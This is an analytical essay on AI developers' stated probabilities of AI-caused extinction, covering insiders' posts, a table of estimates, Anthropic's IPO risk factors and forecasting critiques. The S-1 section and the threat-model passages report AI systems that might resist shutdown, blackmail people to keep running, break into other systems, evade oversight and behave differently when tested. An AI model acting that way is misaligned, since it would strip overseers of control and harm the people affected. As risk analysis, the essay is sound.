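# The stated chance that AI destroys humanity, and how to weigh it against AI's benefits

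## What AI developers have said, and the argument built on it

Philosophers and computer scientists have considered for decades whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Since 2023, chief executives and senior researchers at the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have also said publicly that AI might kill everyone, or do something comparably bad. Several of them have put the chance at 10% or more, and they have kept building AI.

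Critics argue that if AI developers themselves see a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying, and the gain on offer is a somewhat more productive economy, the trade is absurd and the companies should stop, or at least slow down. Whether the argument works depends partly on economics and ethics, but it starts from a factual claim about what developers believe. Developers' statements differ a good deal in the outcome predicted, the period covered and the conditions attached.

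### The posts of 8 and 9 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text), first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives most of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. He added that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out.

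Coxon gave no probability in that sentence. He was reporting what colleagues at two companies think, and he added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

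In a follow-up post, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. Coxon made the same distinction in an interview with CNN. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. Both men were talking about a system that did not yet exist in September 2026 and that they expected their own industry to build.

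Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check themselves), posted a third statement, which he labelled as personal. He wrote that developers believe AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Marks, developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, as they can with ordinary software. They can nudge it towards better behaviour, but they have no method that aligns it robustly. Insofar as a plan exists, he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align the next generation better than humans can align the current one.

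People have tended to read the three posts as one claim. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed them side by side under a summary saying the researchers warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". That fits Coxon's wording and perhaps Marks's, but not Hubinger's, because "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The outcomes also differ, since Hubinger wrote of all humans dying, while Marks's bracketed phrase includes other outcomes of similar gravity.

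Press coverage has also blurred whose figure the 10% is. It is Hubinger's personal estimate; Coxon's thread has no such number, and Anthropic has not adopted it. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, correctly attributed the figure to "an Anthropic researcher", but the page title of the same Fox Business article said a "senior Anthropic official" "admits" that the risk exceeds 10%. The word "admits" makes a guess sound like a fact that the company had been holding back. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, wrote for Reuters that Hubinger's estimate echoed a sentiment of Coxon's. The two do share the worry, but a quick reader could conclude that Coxon also gave the number.

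Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In August it had published a risk assessment, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* summarises. Anthropic rated the risk of a misaligned model exploiting a powerful organisation's systems as low. It gave a similar rating to the risk that highly capable AI would automate research and development and go on to cause a catastrophe. It was "less confident in this assessment" than before, and it reported early signs that AI progress might be accelerating. None of this contradicts Hubinger, who cited the assessment himself, because Anthropic was rating the models it had and he was guessing about ones that might come later. He thinks the risk is low now and rises steeply if recursive self-improvement takes hold, so a 10% chance over ten years clearly does not mean about 1% each year.

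In later interviews Coxon shortened his timescale. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". These statements are about when humans might lose control of AI, or lose the chance to prevent that, not about extinction by 2027.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the thread had more than 115 million views within about a day, and that Coxon had left two months before any of his equity in Anthropic vested. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same thing.

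### What "doom" covers

People in the field usually express such estimates as a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on the internet forum LessWrong, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems taking lasting control of the world but leaving people alive. Extinction risk is narrower. It is the probability that every human dies from a given cause within a stated period.

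Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's extinction figure cannot be higher than their figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause over the same period. It can be much lower. Someone who thinks AI would probably keep humans alive after taking over could, without contradiction, give 25% for existential catastrophe and 2% for extinction. People rarely give both figures, and they do not always say which one they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

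A p(doom) can also include either or both of two broad causes that Axios describes. In the first, people use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. In the second, people lose control of the AI, which evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and pursues goals nobody gave it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio included both in his 2023 estimate of about 20%. He said he had combined a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade with a better-than-even chance that AI, or humans using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Solving alignment completely would lower his estimate, but not to zero, because someone could still use a perfectly obedient AI to kill people.

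Developers use several names for roughly the same kind of AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system that carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This description at least makes clear why someone might worry about a population of fast workers the size of a country, whose makers cannot verify their goals. A reader who pictures today's chat assistants instead will find a 10% extinction risk baffling.

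### The record before and after September 2026

Developers said such things well before the current companies had products to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of about 5% to 50% in a written interview on LessWrong in 2011. In February 2015, Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

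The best-known collective document is the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its single sentence calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and more than 100 professors of AI, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the current systems. David Krueger, a researcher, proposed the one-sentence format so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or thought it likely.

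The table lists statements by people who build or have built AI, along with two collective or corporate documents. "Not stated" means the speaker did not specify the item in that statement.

| Speaker | Role | Date | Outcome | Figure | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Later chief executive of OpenAI | February 2015 | End of humanity's existence | None; "probably" the greatest threat | Not stated | Superhuman machine intelligence |
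| Paul Christiano | Formerly led alignment work at OpenAI | April 2023 | Most or all humans die | About 20% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| Paul Christiano | As above | April 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future | About 50% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| Statement on AI Risk | Signatories include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | May 2023 | Extinction | None | Not stated | Not stated |
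| Jan Leike | Then at OpenAI, later at Anthropic | July 2023 | p(doom), undefined | 10–90% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic pioneer of neural networks | July 2023 | "Turns out catastrophic" | About 20% | Partly a decade | Not stated |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | p(doom), undefined | Above zero | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun | Then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Below 0.01% | Not stated | Not stated |
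| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks, formerly at Google | June 2024 | p(doom); extinction in other statements | 10–20%; above 50% on his own impression alone | Three decades in other statements | Not stated |
| Benjamin Mann | Co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | p(doom), undefined | 0–10% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not stated | Not stated |
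| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025 | p(doom), undefined | Above zero; "big enough to take seriously" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Various | p(doom), undefined | About 20% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Extinction | "Not zero" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | None | By the end of the decade | Not stated |
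| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | All humans die | Above 10% | Within the next decade | Not stated |
| Samuel Marks | Scalable oversight lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None | Could be the next few years | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute | October 2026 | p(doom), undefined | 50% | Not stated | Someone builds superintelligence |
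| Anthropic | Company filing | October 2026 | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None | Not stated | Too few safeguards and too little oversight |

The critics' argument requires a probability of human extinction over a definite period, and very few of these rows contain one. Hubinger's does, and Hinton's does if you combine his statements. Christiano's comes close, but his period starts only when powerful AI arrives. Most of the other figures are for an outcome that the speaker did not define or that plainly includes more than extinction.

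Amodei's 25% is the figure most often taken to mean more than he said. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and elsewhere he has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reported the first remark as a 25% chance that the future would go really badly and added its own explanation, in brackets, that this meant "our existence". Amodei may well have meant to include extinction, but "really, really badly" also describes a world under a permanent AI-run dictatorship, and perhaps one in which an engineered pandemic killed a billion people. It would therefore be a mistake to use 25% in a calculation as the probability that everyone dies.

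Ibrahim's remark is even less of an estimate. "It's not zero," she told Royle, and anything beyond that was "just me guessing". This is compatible with every view except certainty that AI is safe. The remark is notable because a serving Google DeepMind executive who had signed the 2023 statement said three years later that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk, but declined to give a percentage. Hassabis and Altman have also declined to give one. Hinton does give percentages, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess, from "gut feeling".

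Irving's 50% and Hubinger's 10% may be closer than they look, because Irving's figure, which expresses his personal uncertainty, applies only if someone builds superintelligence. To compare it with an unconditional figure, one has to multiply it by the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period. A person who accepted Irving's figure and put that chance at 40% over the next ten years would get a ten-year risk of 20% from this source. Someone who also accepted Irving's figure but put the chance at 10% would get 5%, half of Hubinger's lower bound.

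LeCun's estimate is at the other end of the range. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, ran AI research at Meta for years and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In 2024 he put the probability below 0.01% and called the event less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. More recently he said that any guess is a wild one, and that AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His estimate and Hubinger's differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Since two people who work on the technology disagree this much, a claim about what "AI developers believe" about extinction risk should name the developers.

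Public statements do not clearly support Marks's remark about seniority. The highest figures come mostly from people who have left the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, has said 70–80%, and David Duvenaud, who once led a safety team at Anthropic, has said 85%. The chief executives have given lower numbers. Marks was describing what colleagues say in private, so his remark could still be true, and Coxon's claim that executives soften their language in public would explain the difference. Outsiders cannot check either account. Critics suspect the opposite bias, that companies inflate the danger to make their products look powerful. People who think the risk is very high are also more likely than others to join a safety team, to resign and to talk to journalists about it, which is a reason not to average the table's figures into a view of "the industry".

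### Anthropic's prospectus

All the numbers above are personal estimates. The closest thing to a corporate position is the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before its sale of shares to the public. This type of filing, called an S-1, must include "risk factors", the developments that could hurt people who buy the shares. They take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

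Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if their developers and operators did not apply enough safeguards and oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It said the danger was particularly great if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them run with "a high degree of autonomy". The warning therefore covers both people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, in each case if safeguards and oversight are inadequate. Anthropic gave no probability in any of the passages the press has quoted.

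According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors about several loss-of-control risks. It said models could "resist shutdown", attempt blackmail to keep themselves running, and break into other organisations' systems in ways their users never intended. The consequences could grow more severe as models gain autonomy. Anthropic also uses its models to develop their successors. It said a flaw could therefore pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard them.

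In an earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed in September before the filing was public, Anthropic wrote that models may notice when someone is testing them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni reported. The company added that some capabilities emerge unexpectedly in training, and that it may discover them only after release, when they have already caused a serious incident. These limits matter for the low rating in the August risk assessment, which depends on the same kind of testing.

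In one respect, a risk factor deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. Companies going public list everything that might go wrong, from the loss of key staff to bad weather, and their lawyers have good reason to include too many warnings rather than too few. Saying that something could happen commits a company to very little. Much of Anthropic's section is also about harm to Anthropic, as the form requires. In one passage, the company warns that a serious incident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. On the other hand, Wang and Soni noted that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might contribute to human extinction. A company that thought the idea fanciful would have had no legal reason to mention it.

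Some readers thought the filing was too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a newsletter writer who follows the company closely, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Hubinger's post partly supports him. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, had said seven weeks earlier that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The company told investors that inadequate safeguards could be catastrophic, which lets a reader assume that adequate ones are available.

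Anthropic warned in the filing that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic AI incident, because the harm might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. If that is right, most of the loss from the worst outcomes would fall on people who hold no shares and have signed no contract, which matters when weighing AI's risks against its benefits. David Hsu, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that this was not an ordinary technology risk. He said Anthropic wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might fall behind capability.

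Before the filing, Anthropic (2026) had already listed loss of control of AI systems among four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, in its June 2026 policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal would require frontier developers to test for these risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. The corporate record therefore supports the claim that Anthropic regards loss of control as a real and possibly catastrophic danger, but not the claim that it puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

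### The argument in premises

The critics' case began to circulate in its current form within a day or two of the September posts. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, conveyed the mood with his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Coxon's resignation did not much surprise him, since former employees had said such things before, but he was shocked that people still at the company agreed. An outsider who predicts disaster is only making a forecast, but someone who says his own work might kill everyone and keeps doing it also raises the question of whether he has permission.

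Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The developers of frontier AI put the chance that it will cause human extinction at p, where p is 10% or thereabouts.
2. The benefits of developing it are modest, such as a few per cent of extra economic output.
3. Modest benefits cannot justify a risk of p that everyone will die.
4. Therefore development should stop, or at least slow down.

Hubinger's belief in a 10% chance does not establish how large the risk is. To conclude from it what anyone should do, one must also assume that his estimate, or the spread of estimates among people like him, is a reasonable guide to the real danger. The argument can do without this assumption if it is used only to charge developers with inconsistency, since a person who sincerely believes in a 10% chance and accepts that the benefits are modest should not be building AI, whatever the true risk. This version is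 easier to defend but proves less, because it applies only to people who hold those beliefs, and a developer who sided with LeCun could ignore it.

The argument also has to compare the risks and benefits of the same systems. When economists call AI's gains modest, they generally mean its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital, and they usually have in mind tools that exist now or soon will. Hubinger's 10% was for superintelligence, and he called the risk from present models low. Weighing the danger of superintelligence against the gains from a coding assistant therefore compares different technologies. To fix this, critics could argue that superintelligence would bring modest gains too, or that society can have most of the gains without building it, but they would need to support whichever claim they made.

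The step from modest benefits to "cannot justify" can rest on either of two ideas. The first is that the expected loss from extinction outweighs the expected benefit. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so any given benefit has a break-even risk, the extinction probability at which the benefit exactly offsets the expected loss. On this view, the argument is that p is above the break-even risk, so a large enough benefit would reverse the conclusion. The second idea is that nobody may impose a chance of death on billions of people without asking them, whatever the expected value. Newport's title refers to a threat, which suggests the second idea. Someone who holds that idea doesn't need the premise that the benefits are modest.

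"Stop, or at least slow down" covers a wide range of policies. If present models carry little risk, the argument is no reason to switch them off, only to avoid building much more capable ones, for a time or under present conditions. The insiders who raised the alarm ask for roughly this, and neither Coxon nor Marks has called for an end to AI. Coxon is optimistic that the American companies can agree to pace themselves, and he thinks that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Marks signed an open letter on pacing the frontier and says that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely.

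Four replies recur in the debate:

- *The number is unfounded:* there is no scientific way to establish p, and Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon's post was vague and came with no proof.
- *The risk is overstated:* LeCun thinks extinction by AI wildly improbable, and Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* answered Coxon's claim that "no other human activity" is as dangerous by pointing to a war involving the largest nuclear arsenal and to greenhouse-gas emissions.
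- *The benefits are large:* Anthropic's prospectus speaks of leaps in curing disease and higher productivity in every sector, and compares AI with electricity and industrialisation.
- *Stopping alone changes nothing:* if one company halts, the others carry on, possibly with less care.

The objection that p is unfounded is weaker than it seems. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% by the same methods, and not knowing whether a technology will kill everyone is an odd reason to proceed with it. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that the risk is low, which takes evidence about AI systems and how people control them, not just doubts about the quality of guesses.

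Developers most often give the reply about stopping alone, which is consistent with everything in the September posts. Marks wrote that developers continue out of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing others who would build the technology less safely or abuse it. Coxon attributed the same belief to Anthropic and resigned because he thought it did not justify the risk.

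## What the probabilities measure

Hubinger's estimate that AI has a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly he expects this to happen, on a scale from 0% (certain it won't) to 100% (certain it will). We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of the days she gave that figure. Hubinger's estimate can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases to count and nobody would be left to record the event if it happened.

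One way to give such a number meaning is to ask which gamble a person would prefer. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% should have no preference between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. For extinction the test is hypothetical, since nobody would be alive to collect the prize, but it still distinguishes a person who means 10% from one who is only expressing worry. A person's degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. For example, they can't give extinction by 2036 a higher chance than extinction by 2056. Within those limits, two well-informed people can hold very different beliefs, and neither has made a measurement the other could repeat. Hinton's remark that such numbers are wild guesses applies to his own 10–20% too.

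Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right about the listeners, but words are ambiguous too. One reader could take "a serious possibility" to mean 2% and another 60%, and Hubinger's number at least rules out 2%.

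Ibrahim's "not zero" is consistent with almost any probability. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is also not zero, but few people think that justifies reorganising the economy. Making a decision requires at least a rough estimate of how large the chance is.

### Outcome, period and condition

A probability of extinction means little unless it comes with the period it covers. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction over ten years and thinks the risk is the same every year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all ten years. Its chance of surviving each year is then 0.9^(1/10), or about 98.95%, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. In general, a probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

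If the same yearly risk continues for thirty years, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the chance of extinction is about 27%. This is less than three times the 10% risk for one decade, because the risk in the second and third decades applies only if humanity has survived until then.

Converting two estimates to the same period can reverse their order. Hinton's 10–20%, taken over the thirty years he has mentioned, works out at roughly 0.35% to 0.74% a year, or 3.5% to 7% over a decade. His upper figure is therefore smaller than Hubinger's lower bound over the same period, even though the stated number is twice as large.

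Like Axios, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened Hubinger's period. Both replaced his ten years with a deadline of 2030, a little over four years after he posted. A 10% risk by then implies about 2.4% a year, more than double the annual risk implied by 10% over ten years.

Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the conversion, but Hubinger and others expect the danger to rise steeply when superintelligence arrives. On that view, the ten-year and thirty-year figures might be nearly equal if superintelligence arrives early and humanity is fairly safe after surviving its arrival. The conversion is therefore useful for catching mismatched figures but a poor guide to how the risk will develop.

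No formula converts the probability of one outcome into the probability of another. Getting from Marks's phrase to extinction alone requires judging what share of his "similarly bad outcomes" would leave nobody alive. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes would be similarly bad.

Many estimates also contain an unstated assumption about what people will do. A reader replying to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates against regulation, because the estimates are low partly because the forecasters expect regulation. With asteroids, one can estimate the natural risk first and then ask how much a deflection mission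 would reduce it. AI has no natural risk to estimate first, since people create both the danger and the safeguards, often in the same company and for the same product.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made the fullest case against using such figures in government. The two computer scientists, who published the essay in their own newsletter, argue that a government owes a justification to the people whose actions it restricts. They say nobody has justified any particular figure in a way that a sceptic would have to accept, though they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

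A forecaster can base a probability on past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Political forecasters can usually find something comparable. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but countries had withdrawn from other agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that line would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

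A forecaster can do without past cases if there is a reliable theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Physicists once settled an extinction risk from a new technology in a similar way. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how, from 1942, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. No one has a comparable calculation for AI, where the unknowns include future inventions and how companies and governments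 will behave.

The remaining grounds for an estimate are judgement and perhaps the forecaster's good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that scoring cannot expose someone who exaggerates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

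The two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and even there the second scores only slightly worse. With a floor of ε (here 0.01), her average disadvantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish a gap from random noise grows as one over the square of the gap. That gives 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion, for the Brier score.

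Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. But nobody is going to make that many careful forecasts, so we cannot use forecasters' records on ordinary questions to decide whether to believe the person who says 1% or the one who says one in a million.

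Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, giving a high number has become a way to show commitment. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who says 0 and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. One who is unsure therefore does better to report the higher end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because they think whoever wants to restrict AI carries the burden of proof. That is a claim about ethics, not forecasting, and someone who thinks developers need permission to endanger others would put the burden on the developers.

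In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding a preface that says the new estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. They warn that policymakers, who are used to forecasts from tested models, may not realise that these estimates do not come from one.

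### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to choose a policy, and each choice makes more sense under some probabilities than others. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would lower the chance of a loss *L* by an amount *d*. By expected value, the precaution is worth taking if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. An official who turns it down is acting as if *d* were smaller than *C*/*L*, even if she never states a number. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge.

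Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments need not maximise expected value and can instead follow a rule such as "no restrictions without public evidence", which requires no probability. But the rule works out well only if the dangers it lets through are small or can be detected in time. Their argument also doesn't support their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since they say that nobody can estimate it. A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that this uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether those policies should also help if it is high.

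A range of probabilities is often enough to decide what to do. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction should prompt very similar responses, because either is far too high and calls for reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. If a measure is worth taking at 1%, it is also worth taking at 25%, so nobody needs to settle which figure is right. The disagreement matters for drastic measures such as halting development, which might be justified at 5% and absurd at one in a million. The plausible range includes probabilities that would justify such measures and probabilities that wouldn't, and more careful wording can't fix that.

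The spread of a person's uncertainty can matter as well as the average. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or almost zero will report 10%, and so will someone who is confident that it is 10%. The first person has much more to gain from research that might show which figure is right. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes a related point about estimates that multiply several uncertain probabilities. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that such averages mislead when the inputs span orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

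In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) shows how a person can act while unsure of the risk. Gowers, a mathematician who had worried more about climate change, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how concerned he ought to be. He reasons that, with more than eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. He therefore needs to estimate how much mathematicians' work would change the risk, rather than the risk itself. That is hardly easier to know, but the work could be worth doing under a wide range of estimates of the risk.

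A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that publishing numbers also makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This works for progress, where results arrive within months or years, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts if the milestones are well defined. It does not work for extinction, and the two sides disagree about whether skill at predicting progress implies skill at predicting extinction.

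### What AI researchers answer

If guesses are unavoidable, asking many people the same carefully worded question is better than collecting remarks from interviews. AI Impacts, Grace's research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. To avoid attracting only people worried about AI, it paid respondents $50 and described the subject in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk.

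The survey gave each participant one of three questions at random:

- the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- the chance that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI systems;
- the chance that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years.

The version with the 100-year limit had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the version without a time limit had the same median and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, but a few very high answers can pull up the mean. For example, if five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%.

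The 14.4% covers both extinction and disempowerment, though people often quote it as the chance of extinction alone, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does. Nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two outcomes. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's weaknesses and says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low.

The question about losing control produced a median of 10%, twice that of the other two. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so a disaster caused that way cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but randomly chosen groups of this size should have given consistent ones. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports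 a larger inconsistency about timing. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

Even so, the survey shows that concern about the danger extends beyond a fringe. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

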